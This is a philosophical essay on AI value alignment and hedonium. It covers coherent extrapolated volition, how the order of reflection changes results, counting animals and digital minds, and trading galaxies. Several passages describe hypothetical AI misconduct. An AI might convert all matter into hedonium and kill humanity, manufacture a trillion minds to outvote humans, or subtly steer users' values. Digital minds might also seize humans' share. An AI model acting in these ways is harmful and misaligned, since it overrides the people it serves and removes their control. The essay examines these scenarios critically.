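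The AI could instead ask each person how she would like to be idealized. Few people have a plan for this, and their answers might depend on things as incidental as the weather or the last book they read. This approach also leaves no room to correct her current opinions about the method. For example, if she learned that her favourite method would make her stop caring about her children, she might reasonably conclude that the method was flawed.

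Asking a person's idealized self to choose the method of extrapolation is circular, and nearly any method can produce a person who approves of it. If a machine brainwashed someone into hedonism, they would probably be grateful afterwards.

*Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that influence their users' preferences, includes a test that runs into this problem. It measures dissatisfaction with a course of events *τ* by

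*D*(*τ*; *θ*),

where *θ* stands for the preferences the person has at the end. Dissatisfaction is high if she looks back and would prefer some readily available change. That is a good way to catch choices people come to regret. But a contented convert to hedonism and a contented convert away from it would both score close to zero, so the test can't choose between them.

More checking doesn't solve the problem either. The AI could require ten copies of her to approve each step after thinking about it for a thousand years, but there is no obvious reason to stop at ten copies or a thousand years.

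Reasonable ways of extrapolating preferences probably lead to roughly the same answer on some questions. For example, it is hard to imagine many people wanting a universe of bricks after careful thought. Agreement about hedonium seems less likely, because Sidgwick and Moore both thought carefully about whether pleasure is the only good and reached opposite conclusions. If they would still disagree after idealization, Yudkowsky's rule about keeping acceptable options open would apply.

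Another argument supports deferring to reflection even if we doubt that it converges. It holds that we gain by following reflection if it converges and lose nothing if it doesn't, because then every outcome is as good as any other. This may persuade someone with no firm views about the future. But a man who is certain that he wants his children to live has a great deal to lose by leaving the decision to a procedure that could have reached either answer.

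### Why trust an idealized self?

David Enoch raises a more basic objection by comparing desires with a watch. If a person's desires *make* things good for her, they can't be inaccurate in the way a watch can, so it isn't clear why anyone should correct them. Enoch suspects that philosophers idealize desires only because the uncorrected ones give implausible answers.

Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, replies that a desire based on a false picture of something isn't fully a desire for that thing. A careful test of which ice cream you like best might have you cleanse your palate between flavours and vary the order, so that toothpaste doesn't spoil the first one. These steps help you find out what each flavour is like, and they don't require a theory of which one you ought to prefer. Sobel thinks idealization does the same for larger choices. Enoch remained unpersuaded in *Idealizing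 Still Not Off the Hook*.

Sobel's reply is convincing for the kind of idealization it covers, and it gives an AI a good reason to tell the violin teacher what hedonium's bliss is like. But CEV also depends on what she would want if she were more the person she wished she were and had grown up farther with other people. Those conditions go beyond describing the options accurately, and they could easily determine what she thinks of hedonium. Nobody knows, either, what starting point for someone's values would be neutral in the way a clean palate is.

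The philosopher Dorsey argues that both sides have overlooked how many purposes idealization can serve. He thinks that if our good depends on our attitudes, we do need to idealize them, but not in the usual way.

A hedonist who thinks pleasure is good whatever anyone wants can easily answer Enoch. She can say that reflection, like the watch, is worth improving because it tracks something independent of it. But if improved reflection led people away from hedonism, she would conclude that it had failed to track what is good, and she would have no moral reason to want an AI to follow their conclusions.

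The AI's designers can avoid much of this dispute by trusting idealized preferences more than their own current guesses, without claiming that those preferences make anything good. Such trust comes in degrees. Most people would probably listen to a version of themselves that had thought for another ten years, but they might be much warier of one that had spent a million years redesigning its own mind and now wanted something it couldn't explain.

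### One woman, two verdicts

Nadia loves her sister and also cares a lot about the happiness of strangers. In a toy model, her attachments to particular people start with a strength of 5, and her wish for as much bliss as possible starts at 4. During the extrapolation, she will study the case for hedonism, which adds 3 to her wish for bliss. She will also think at length about what her attachments mean to her, which adds 3 to their strength.

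Nadia dislikes being torn between her two motives and wishes she were more single-minded. So after each stage, she halves the strength of the weaker one.

| Stage | Hedonism first: bliss / attachments | Attachments first: bliss / attachments |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 4 / 5 | 4 / 5 |
| After the first subject | 7 / 5 | 4 / 8 |
| After the first edit | 7 / 2.5 | 2 / 8 |
| After the second subject | 7 / 5.5 | 5 / 8 |
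| After the second edit | 7 / 2.75 | 2.5 / 8 |

When Nadia starts with hedonism, she reads Sidgwick and then some evolutionary debunking arguments, which try to undermine our values by explaining how evolution produced them. Dale and Saad, in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, note that such arguments require drastic revisions to human values. Nadia decides that her special love for her sister is just a means of spreading genes, and she weakens it. When she later reads Moore's defence of love and beauty, it seems to describe a taste she used to have. She ends up wanting hedonium everywhere and is relieved that she got rid of the feelings that would have stopped her.

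When she starts with her attachments, she promises herself never to weaken her love for her sister or her wish that people should go on sharing their lives. Then she reads the same books. Their conclusion conflicts with her promise, so she looks for a faulty premise. She notices that evolution gave her a liking for pleasure too, and she reduces her enthusiasm for bliss. She ends up opposed to converting the universe into hedonium, and is relieved that she made the promise before reading them.

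Both verdicts are stable, since each Nadia would reach the same conclusion if she went through both subjects again in the same order, editing as before. The two Nadias know the same facts and have read the same arguments. The hedonist thinks her counterpart never overcame a bias towards her own family, while her counterpart thinks the hedonist removed the part of herself that would have objected.

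The order matters here only because Nadia edits her motives before she has heard everything. Without the edits, she would finish with 7 for bliss and 8 for attachments whichever subject came first. An AI could therefore forbid editing until the end, which seems a sensible precaution. Nadia would then halve her wish for bliss and reject hedonium.

But waiting isn't neutral either. A hedonist could object that Nadia can't judge the case fairly while she is so attached to her sister, just as a judge shouldn't preside over her own sister's trial. A small change in her starting preferences would also reverse the result. If her wish for bliss had started at 5 and her attachments at 4, she would have halved her attachments at the end instead.

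The AI could also run the extrapolation in every possible order and see which verdict is more common, but it would have to decide which orders to count. If it shuffled forty short arguments for hedonism with three long ones for attachment, Nadia would hear a hedonist argument first 93% of the time. If it kept the arguments on each subject together and shuffled only the two subjects, she would start with hedonism half the time.

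People who design AI systems to help with moral reflection already face a milder form of this problem. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes hypothetical AI "reflectors" that answer a person's factual questions and offer other perspectives. It warns that people may rely on such systems too much and give in to whatever they suggest. A reflector could also influence Nadia's verdict by choosing which perspective she sees first, even if it makes no suggestions and says nothing false.

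*Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI assistants, gives criteria for telling when an assistant has distorted someone's values. A change of mind counts as genuine moral learning if the person reflects on the new view, integrates it thoughtfully and feels that it authentically represents their values. These criteria are reasonable for spotting people who have let a chatbot do their moral thinking, but both Nadias would meet them, so an AI can't use them to decide which Nadia to follow.

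### How different are other people?

If one woman can reach opposite verdicts, two strangers may well disagree even more. Carlsmith develops this worry by applying an argument about AI to humans. Yudkowsky expects an AI's goals to drift almost anywhere when it reflects, because reality corrects false beliefs but not goals. Carlsmith asks which part of this argument doesn't apply to people, who also have competing motives they have to sort out somehow.

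Classical and negative utilitarians have similar bodies and brains, which an AI lacks, and they also share styles of thinking and even read the same blogs. Yet given unlimited power, classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians might prefer it empty. Many people's values are also partly selfish. If Bob wants pleasure for Bob and Sally wants pleasure for Sally, they can agree completely about what pleasure is and still want different futures.

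People today agree widely that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* argues that this is weak evidence that their deeper values are close, because all three are useful for almost any goal. For example, a hedonist and a desire theorist can both want to cure malaria, but if they could design a galaxy from scratch, the hedonist might have no further use for healthy human bodies.

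If value is as fragile as Yudkowsky suggests, a hedonist minority would have a strong motive to exclude everyone else's preferences from the extrapolation, even those of hedonists with a different theory of pleasure. Their opponents would have the same motive to exclude hedonists. If some people would want hedonium after careful reflection, its opponents also couldn't claim that human values as such oppose it. They could still claim that most people would reject it, but they would need evidence for that.

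Carlsmith doesn't endorse this bleak picture. He thinks a great many people would do far better with the universe than a paperclip maximizer would. He also points out that someone with this fear, who trusts only values exactly like his own, couldn't trust himself after reading a book or falling in love, since either might change his values slightly.

This is a serious problem for anyone who combines extreme fragility with idealized preferences. If value is that fragile, Nadia's present self would have to regard both of her later selves as dangerous strangers, and extrapolating her preferences would be pointless. To defer to her idealized self, she has to believe that her values can change a good deal without losing what matters. If she believes that, she has less reason to assume that her neighbours' values are worthless to her, though she could still think hedonium is too large a change.

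Carlsmith adds that much of the danger comes from imagining that one agent gets to rearrange everything. People with different values have always lived together, partly because none had that much power. One reader pointed out that ordinary population growth fills the world with people who don't share our values, and this doesn't seem to make us worse off. A balance of power would let groups bargain with each other, though it wouldn't settle whether hedonium is worth wanting.

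Some recent work does not look for a single endpoint. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) rejects the idea that humanity has a hidden goal for an AI to discover. *Positive Alignment* (2026) doesn't assume that human flourishing leads to one coherent endpoint, and describes many people and AI systems pursuing different goals. These approaches don't require working out whether humanity as a whole would endorse hedonium, but someone would still have to decide whether the people who want it may make some.

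*Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) describes a method that asks people to reflect on their values but doesn't require everyone to agree. Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues had a chatbot interview people about how ChatGPT should answer a girl who asked it for advice. Some people began with answers like "Don't do it, as it says in the Bible". After reflecting, they paid attention to things like whether she could talk to mentors with more life experience. The researchers then built a "Moral Graph", which records how people compare such values in particular situations. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value hadn't won.

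That is an encouraging sign that people can accept losing. But little is at stake for them in an argument about a chatbot's advice, and hedonists might feel differently about losing a dispute over what to do with the universe. The method also filters out things that people want only as a means to something else. A hedonist thinks friendship is one of those things, so people would have to settle much of the dispute about hedonism before they could apply the filter.

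### Infants and animals

In Arbital's version of CEV, the AI extrapolates the volitions of all humans who exist when it starts. That includes infants, who have almost no opinions and want little beyond milk, warmth and company. Nearly everything else in a baby's extrapolated volition would come from the upbringing the AI imagined for her, and it might differ greatly depending on whether she grew up among hedonists or musicians. The AI could be confident that she wouldn't want to be in pain, but it would have little basis for deciding whether she would want galaxies turned into hedonium.

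Moret, in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, proposes extrapolating the preferences of every being that has a non-negligible chance of being sentient, including animals and digital minds. If an AI extrapolated the preferences of only men, or only the head of the company that built it, they might turn out on reflection to care about everyone else, but the people left out wouldn't want to depend on that. Moret thinks animals are in a worse position than those people, given how humans treat them on factory farms. His main fear is suffering on an astronomical scale, which could happen if people spread wildlife to other planets or ran detailed simulations containing suffering minds.

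Including animals could greatly increase the weight of pleasure and pain. Moret holds that every sentient being at least wants to have pleasant experiences and avoid unpleasant ones, and many animals may want little else. Suppose 20% of what an average human wants on reflection concerns pleasure and pain, compared with 95% for an average mouse, and there are ten mice for every human.

| Who counts | Share of all concern that is about pleasure and pain |
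| --- | --- |
| Humans only | 20% |
| Humans, and each mouse as a tenth of a human | 58% |
| Humans, and each mouse equally | 88% |

But a mouse can want pleasure without wanting hedonium. It wants to be warm and safe itself. It has no opinion about distant galaxies, and it presumably wouldn't welcome being used as raw material for another being's pleasure. Adding the mice would therefore push the AI strongly towards relieving suffering and making existing animals comfortable. Adding them would favour hedonium only if the extrapolated mice came to care about pleasure wherever it occurs.

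Nobody knows whether extrapolated squirrels would endorse hedonium. Moret accepts that an extrapolated squirrel might have strange preferences that we can't predict. A squirrel that knew everything the AI knew, and had thought about it for centuries, would have little in common with a real squirrel. Since most of its preferences would come from the extrapolation, the choice of procedure would matter even more than it does for Nadia.

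Yudkowsky gave such unpredictable preferences as one reason to leave animals out. He also thought that including animals would be unfair to people who don't want them included, and that a procedure limited to humans is simpler. Moret answers that simplicity is a poor guide, since extrapolating one person would be simpler still. This seems right. He also argues that even if some predators had violent wishes, their potential victims would count too and would object very strongly. That makes a universe of suffering unlikely, but people could still dislike what the animals chose instead.

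Moret isn't certain that anyone should try to carry out his proposal. Pushing for it could provoke a backlash that leaves animals worse off. An AI that valued digital minds might also create huge numbers of them and, through some error, fail to notice that they are suffering.

### Voters made to order

Including digital minds creates another problem, because an AI can manufacture them. An AI told to do whatever would best satisfy everyone who exists afterwards could create a trillion minds that all want the universe to become hedonium. Eight billion humans would then make up about 0.8% of the population, and the AI could satisfy nearly everyone by converting the universe, without having changed any human's mind. The same method would work with a trillion minds that want paperclips, so the result would not be evidence that hedonium is worth wanting.

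The voters probably could not be hedonium themselves, because a blissful mind without memory or language has no view about what should happen to other galaxies. Someone who wanted to win this way would need voters with minds complex enough to prefer hedonium, at least until the vote was over.

Moret's solution is for the AI to act, at each moment, only on the extrapolated preferences of those who already exist. They decide which new minds to create, knowing that the newcomers' preferences will count as soon as they exist. Moret therefore expects them not to create a trillion easily satisfied minds whose preferences would outweigh their own.

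This stops the AI from choosing its own electorate, but it can also turn passive endorsement of hedonium into opposition. Suppose there are 1,000 people, of whom 150 want hedonium everywhere and 850 don't object to it in one remote galaxy. If the 850 let the others put 900 digital people there who also want hedonium everywhere, 1,050 out of 1,900 people will want it, a 55% majority. To prevent this, the 850 would have to refuse even the first galaxy, although they have nothing against the hedonium itself.

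Counting only the humans alive at the start would remove that worry, but it would leave all later minds dependent on those humans' goodwill, which is what Moret wanted to avoid. A compromise would protect every new mind from suffering without giving it a say over unused galaxies. The 850 could then allow the remote galaxy without risking their own.

The compromise is easy to defend against minds built to favour hedonium, because their makers chose their opinion before they could think about it. It is much harder to defend against a digital mind that began with no view, read Sidgwick and Moore, and became a hedonist on its own.

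## Could hedonium get a share of the universe without winning everyone over?

Hedonists may never persuade everyone else that hedonium is worth making. They could still get it if an AI followed morality instead of people's wishes, or if hedonists struck a deal with people who want other things.

### An AI that does what is right

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considers an AI whose goal is to do whatever is morally right. Its programmers wouldn't need to know what is right, because a superintelligence could presumably work it out better than they could. They also wouldn't have to decide whose wishes to extrapolate or how much agreement to require, as they would with coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). If humanity's idealized wishes turned out to be vile, the AI wouldn't carry them out. If it concluded that there were no moral truths, it could fall back on CEV or shut itself down.

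Suppose the AI finds instead that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. In Bostrom's version, an act is right only if no other feasible act would produce a greater balance of pleasure over suffering. The AI would then turn everything within reach into hedonium, even if every living person would have rejected this after a thousand years of thought. Everyone would probably die, losing the far longer and richer lives that a friendlier superintelligence could have given them.

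Häggström raises a gloomier possibility in *Superintelligence odds and ends II*. A hedonistic AI might discover that every sentient being suffers more than it enjoys, and that evolution has deluded us about how happy we are. The best achievable total of pleasure minus suffering would then be zero, and the AI would exterminate all sentient life. But evolution could have deluded only minds that evolved, and an engineer designing a mind from scratch could presumably leave the suffering out. An AI that learned this about us would therefore have more reason to replace us with hedonium than to leave the universe empty.

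Under Bostrom's second proposal, the AI would consider only morally permissible acts and choose the one that humanity's CEV prefers. How much safer this is depends on what morality permits. If morality mostly forbids things like murder and theft, a huge range of futures would be permissible, and people's wishes would decide among them. But on Bostrom's strict version of hedonistic utilitarianism, an act is permissible only if nothing else would produce a better balance of pleasure, so CEV could only break ties. If two designs of hedonium produced exactly the same amount of pleasure, people would die under either design, and their idealized wishes would only settle which one the AI used.

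A less demanding hedonist might say that any act is permissible if it leaves the world much happier than before. An AI that followed this rule could keep humanity alive. So the second proposal is dangerous only if morality requires the best possible outcome, and many people who think pleasure is the only good don't believe it does.

### One galaxy in a hundred billion

If the Milky Way were kept as a preserve, as Bostrom suggests, a hedonist would give up about one galaxy in a hundred billion, or 0.000000001% of the available pleasure. That is like setting aside 1,500 square metres, about a fifth of a football pitch, from all the land on Earth.

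Häggström objects that the loss inside that one galaxy would still be enormous. In his illustrative figures, the galaxy could hold 10²⁴ thriving beings or 10⁴⁵ blissful ones, so the preserve gives up 10²¹ blissful lives for every life it protects. If each of the other galaxies could also hold 10⁴⁵ blissful beings, the universe could hold 10⁵⁶. The preserve would reduce that total by 10⁴⁵, or one part in a hundred billion.

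If the value of pleasures simply adds up, converting the Milky Way into hedonium would do as much good in a universe of ten galaxies as in one of a hundred billion.

The fraction of the universe set aside as a preserve starts to matter if extra pleasure has diminishing value. Suppose the value of the universe is the square root of the number of blissful beings in it. Filling the Milky Way would add about 3 × 10²² units of value if there were no other hedonium, but only 5 × 10¹⁶ if every other galaxy were already full. Keeping the Milky Way as a preserve would therefore give up about 600,000 times less value in the second case. But a hedonistic utilitarian of Bostrom's kind thinks each blissful being adds the same value, however many already exist.

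Bostrom's claim that someone who prefers the preserve can still place great weight on morality is doubtful if the theory is true. People with a whole galaxy to live in might hardly notice giving up a hundred billion others. Morality and self-interest seriously conflict only over the Milky Way, and there someone who prefers the preserve chooses self-interest even at a ratio of 10²¹ lives to one. Häggström seems to be right that this doesn't give morality much weight.

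One participant in *Superintelligence 24*, Grace's (2015) online discussion of Bostrom's proposals, was shocked by Häggström's objection. The participant argued that people who had built a safe superintelligence and filled more than 99.9% of the universe with good things would hardly be monsters for wanting one galaxy to celebrate in. The two main reasons were that these people might still be unsure what morality requires, and that they may be more likely to build the AI correctly if their descendants will let them use some of the galaxy's resources for themselves.

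The first reason doesn't apply to Bostrom's example, in which the AI knows that hedonistic utilitarianism is true. Outside the example, it is a good reason, because the preserve takes very few resources and protects against the possibility that hedonism is false or that hedonium feels nothing.

The second reason applies even if hedonism is certainly true. Bostrom notes that a less ambitious plan could be morally better if it were more likely to happen. Suppose full conversion has a 1% chance of success because nearly everyone would fight it, while conversion with a preserve has a 2% chance. Offering the preserve would almost double the expected pleasure. A hedonist should offer it if doing so raises the chance of success by more than one hundred-billionth of its original value.

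This gives hedonists a reason to promise a preserve before anyone has built the AI, but no reason to keep the promise once they control it. They still fully endorse hedonium, since they would convert the Milky Way too if they could, whereas Bostrom only partially endorses it because he would want to keep the Milky Way anyway.

### Why both sides could do well

Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, describe a more generous version of the deal. They discuss "super-beneficiaries", beings that get far more well-being from the same resources than humans do. For a hedonist, hedonium would be the extreme case. One policy gives all resources to humans, another gives them all to super-beneficiaries, and a third gives super-beneficiaries 99.99% and humans 0.01%.

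By a total utilitarian's standard, the third policy is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. By ordinary human standards, Shulman and Bostrom think it might be at least 90% as good as giving humans everything, because even a 0.01% share would make humans astronomically wealthy. If the universe has a hundred billion usable galaxies, that share would be ten million galaxies.

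The alternative may be a fight. If two equally strong groups fought for everything, each would have a 50% chance of getting what it wanted and a 50% chance of nothing. Under the third policy, one would be certain to get 99.99% of what it wanted and the other 90%. Tomasik (2013), in *Gains from Trade through Compromise*, argues more generally that groups with different values can both expect to do better by compromising than by fighting until one wins everything.

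*Paretotopian Goal Alignment* adds that rapid growth makes people less greedy. If total resources grew a thousandfold, half of them would be 500 times today's total and 90% would be 900 times. Someone who values wealth by the number of times it doubles would see these as about 9.0 and 9.8 doublings, a difference too small to fight a war over. A classical utilitarian would still think 900 was 80% better than 500. But a trade requires only one side to lose interest in getting more, since the other can then get the extra resources by giving up little in return.

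### Trading galaxies

Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill put more hope in trade than in agreement. Their essay *Convergence and Compromise*, part of the Forethought series on making the future very good that MacAskill (2025) introduces in *Better Futures*, gives several reasons to doubt that reflection will bring people together. One is that humanity has done little moral reflection so far, so people whose views are close now could end up far apart, like two people who walk a long way in different directions from the same spot.

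Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that convergence is unlikely whether or not there are objective moral truths. If there are, the truth may seem alien to most people, who may refuse to act on it or avoid learning it. If there aren't, nothing obvious would lead people with different starting points to the same view. A universe of hedonium could be objectively best but appeal to almost no one, or there could be no objective truth about its value and it could appeal to only some people.

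Hedonium could get a share through trade, without anyone changing their mind. In the essay's main example, most people want a recognizable utopia and a smaller group are total utilitarians. The majority could take the Milky Way and the utilitarians could take every other accessible galaxy, and each group would get nearly everything it wanted. This might work even if the utilitarians were a small minority. Similarly, a rich collector who badly wants every Roman coin with Julius Caesar's portrait can own most of them without owning much of the world's wealth, because other people would rather have the money.

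Suppose there are 100 galaxies, 10 of them nearby and 90 distant. Settlers own 90% of each kind, and hedonists own the rest. The settlers value a nearby galaxy at 10 points and a distant one at 0.1, since they would rarely visit it. The hedonists, who plan to make hedonium, value every galaxy at 1 point.

| Deal | Settlers own | Hedonists own | Value to settlers | Value to hedonists |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
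| No trade | 9 nearby, 81 distant | 1 nearby, 9 distant | 98.1 | 10 |
| 1 nearby for 50 distant | 10 nearby, 31 distant | 59 distant | 103.1 | 59 |
| 1 nearby for 81 distant | 10 nearby | 90 distant | 100 | 90 |

Both groups gain from either trade. In the last row, hedonists who started with a tenth of the galaxies end up with nine-tenths, and the settlers are still better off than before. Most of the universe becomes hedonium, as it might if everyone partially endorsed hedonium, but here only the hedonists endorse it, and they want it everywhere. The settlers don't want any hedonium, but they don't mind what happens to galaxies they have sold.

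The result depends on the settlers' lack of interest in distant galaxies. If they also valued a distant galaxy at 10 points, they would want something worth 10 points in exchange for each one, and the hedonists would have nothing to offer. Moorhouse and MacAskill warn that this could happen, because as people become very rich, they will spend more on whatever they never tire of, which needn't be altruistic. Someone might want a thousand more blissful copies of themselves, or collect galaxies for the sake of owning them. Billionaires today have about $16 trillion, which might earn $800 billion a year, and they give away about $50 billion a year, or 6% of those earnings.

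Two groups that each want every galaxy can sometimes compromise by filling them all with something both value. If one group values bliss and the other wisdom, they could create people who are very blissful and very wise. Both groups would prefer this to an equal split of the galaxies if each considered the shared society more than half as good as its own ideal. A group that wants hedonium seems unlikely to think so, because wisdom would need the memory and reasoning that hedonium leaves out. If the shared society produced only 1% as much pleasure as hedonium, the hedonists would rather have half the galaxies.

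The essay notes that similar views can be especially hard to reconcile. Two people who want to worship different gods have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Similarly, two hedonists with different theories of pleasure might find it harder to trade with each other than with the settlers.

Moorhouse and MacAskill don't think trade makes a nearly ideal future likely, but it makes them more hopeful. MacAskill once put the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, at less than 1% of what it could be. The arguments in their essay led him to raise that estimate to between 5% and 10%.

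### Can a minority afford it?

Shulman has argued that creating happiness on a cosmic scale needn't slow a civilization's expansion much. A civilization that wants to fill the stars with happy lives could send out probes as aggressively as one that only wants to spread, and start making happiness only after the probes reached the most distant galaxies they could. The extra instructions might increase what each probe has to store by a billionth and slow it by a trillionth. Over ten billion light-years, it would fall a hundredth of a light-year behind. The lag could not grow much larger, because the expansion of the universe puts more distant galaxies out of reach.

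The same reasoning applies to hedonium, so hedonists wouldn't necessarily lose the race for distant galaxies. But they would have to be patient enough to leave the early galaxies unconverted, and they would need some way to defend what they had claimed.

Shulman also suggested that a passionate minority could use hedonium to offset suffering across a much larger volume of other people's simulations, if private property survived and nobody banned hedonium. If a galaxy of hedonium contained a thousand times as much pleasure as an ordinary galaxy contained net suffering, the minority would need only about one galaxy in a thousand to offset the rest. Someone who thinks pleasure can't make up for another being's pain would reject this calculation.

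Hedonium could also get resources from people who are mostly selfish. Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* imagines a million people who each own a distant galaxy. Each can fill it with simulations of themselves or with something that everyone values, perhaps hedonium or happy civilizations. Suppose each person gets 1 point from a galaxy of their own simulations, nothing from a galaxy of anyone else's, and 0.001 points from each galaxy of hedonium, whoever owns it. If they decide separately, they all choose the simulations and get 1 point each. If they all agree to make hedonium, they each get 1,000 points.

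Here everyone endorses hedonium only partially, yet it fills all million galaxies. Any one person would still do slightly better by breaking the agreement, so the group would need a way to enforce it. Its members would also have to value the same thing. If they got 0.002 points from a galaxy of happy civilization, they would fund that instead, and no galaxies would go to hedonium.

### Threats and broken promises

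The stronger party to any deal could cheat later. Shulman and Bostrom think it is easier to describe a future in which humans and digital minds both do well than to make it last. If digital minds outnumbered and outpaced humans, they might take the humans' last 0.01%. One possible safeguard is to create a large majority of happy digital minds that want to uphold the agreement. Shulman and Bostrom think this could be defensible, and compare it to the way societies protect minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. But they worry that it may be objectionable to engineer a mind so that it is sure to consent.

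Hedonium itself would be an unusually safe neighbour because it would not make plans or try to take over the Milky Way. The people or machines that made it could be dangerous if they wanted to make more.

Bargaining can also go wrong before there is a deal. Bostrom points out that a machine might be able to commit itself to refusing any offer that gave it less than 99% of the gains, and prove to everyone that it had done so. The first to do this could take nearly all the benefit. In the galaxy example, the settlers could insist on swapping one nearby galaxy for a single distant one plus a promise of something else, or the hedonists could insist on 81. If the two sides made incompatible commitments, they might not trade at all.

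Threats are a worse problem, because they can lead to a worse outcome than if nobody had bargained. Someone who doesn't care about suffering could threaten to create a great deal of it unless the hedonists handed over their galaxies. Hedonists would be easy to blackmail if hardware for producing pain were easier to develop than hardware for producing pleasure, which Knutsson suggests might be true even if both used energy equally efficiently once built.

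Suppose someone uses 1% of all resources to carry out such threats and the other 99% goes to hedonium, with each percentage point producing one unit of pain or pleasure. A hedonist who weighs pain and pleasure equally gets a total of 99 − 1 = 98. Someone who thinks a unit of pain matters a hundred times as much as a unit of pleasure gets 99 − 100 = −1, and would prefer an empty universe. Moorhouse and MacAskill therefore think preventing threats is very valuable, though they aren't sure that all groups would accept a legal system that did so.

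Hedonists also need something to trade. If one person controlled the whole universe and found hedonium pointless, hedonists would have nothing to offer in exchange for it. They might do nearly as badly if a majority could outlaw whatever it disliked, even if most people disliked hedonium only slightly.

### People who want no hedonium anywhere

Unlike the settlers, other people might object strongly to what the hedonists did with their galaxies. A participant in Grace's discussion pointed out that some moral views can't coexist even in different galaxies. For example, a group that values noble struggle might allow more suffering in its galaxy than a negative utilitarian could accept.

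A comment in *What are your thoughts on A longtermist critique* applies this to hedonium. In its example, a third of humanity thinks pleasure without liberty is worse than meaningless, another third cares most about earning one's rewards, and the last third wants pure bliss. Suppose the universe has 99 galaxies and each group gets 33, valuing each of its own galaxies at +1 and each of the others at −1. Each group would score 33 − 66 = −33, so all three would prefer an empty universe to an equal split. If they valued other people's galaxies at −0.5, they would be indifferent, and with any milder dislike they would prefer the split.

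Dividing the universe works only if people's objections to distant hedonium are fairly weak compared with their enthusiasm for their own projects. Most people's objections may be that weak. Someone who finds hedonium dull or sad would probably not give up half of their own galaxies to prevent it, though someone who believes that creating mindless bliss is a desecration might.

The participant in Grace's discussion wondered whether an AI should restrict which preferences count. If it counted only people's preferences about themselves, nobody could veto hedonium in a distant galaxy. But the hedonists' wish for hedonium there is about minds other than their own, so it wouldn't count either. A different rule would count what people favour for others but not what they oppose, which would keep the hedonists' wish and remove the vetoes. It would also exclude objections to somebody torturing other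 minds, unless those minds' own preferences counted too.

### Leaving the neighbours alone

In *Being Nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith offers a better way to decide which objections should count. Clippy is a hypothetical AI that turns everything into paperclips. Carlsmith notes that utilitarianism has the same problem in theory, since a powerful enough utilitarian would use your atoms to make hedonium. He thinks decent people have different goals from Clippy and also give some weight to what others want, even when they don't want the same things. If you woke up in a peaceful civilization of paperclip makers, you could prefer joy to paperclips and still think it wrong to seize their factories.

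Carlsmith imagines a group of kind, law-abiding people who spend their spare money on paperclips. Their neighbours may find this odd, but most would say that what people keep in their own garages is their own business. He calls a wish to control what others keep there a "meddling preference". The same tolerance would apply to a group that bought unused galaxies and filled them with hedonium, as long as they didn't kill anybody to get the atoms.

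This gives hedonists some protection from people who merely find hedonium distasteful, but they would have to tolerate a lot in return. A strict classical utilitarian would have to leave every human city alone despite thinking it a waste of matter. Hedonists who can't accept that have no claim to their neighbours' tolerance, because they plan to kill those neighbours.

Tolerance has limits even on someone's own property. Carlsmith says that nobody may abuse a child at home or a suffering digital mind on a personal computer. Hedonium doesn't suffer, so it seems to pass this test. An opponent could answer that we would be horrified if a couple deliberately had a child with no memory or language, however happy the child was. But we tend to think that the child could have had a fuller life if its parents had chosen differently, whereas a hedonium mind could never have been anything else. People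 may reasonably disagree about whether creating a hedonium mind wrongs it.

It is also unclear who owns a galaxy that nobody has reached. Carlsmith doesn't think distant galaxies are already "ours". He compares a dispute over them to two countries racing to settle empty land, not to one country invading the other. On this view, hedonists and their opponents may compete for galaxies, as long as they compete peacefully.

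Carlsmith still thinks it matters who wins. He would consider it a catastrophic waste if the paperclip makers came to own almost all the galaxies, even if they respected everyone's rights. Tolerance alone could lead to a future with no love or joy, so people who value these things also have to work for them. A hedonist could argue in the same way that people who value bliss have to work for it.

Someone can therefore allow hedonium without even passively endorsing it. A woman may think her neighbour's galaxy of hedonium is a terrible waste, argue against it, and still believe she has no right to stop him. An AI that asked only what she would like the galaxy to contain would count her as an opponent and might ban the hedonium on her behalf, even though she would tell the AI to leave her neighbour alone if it asked what she wanted it to do.
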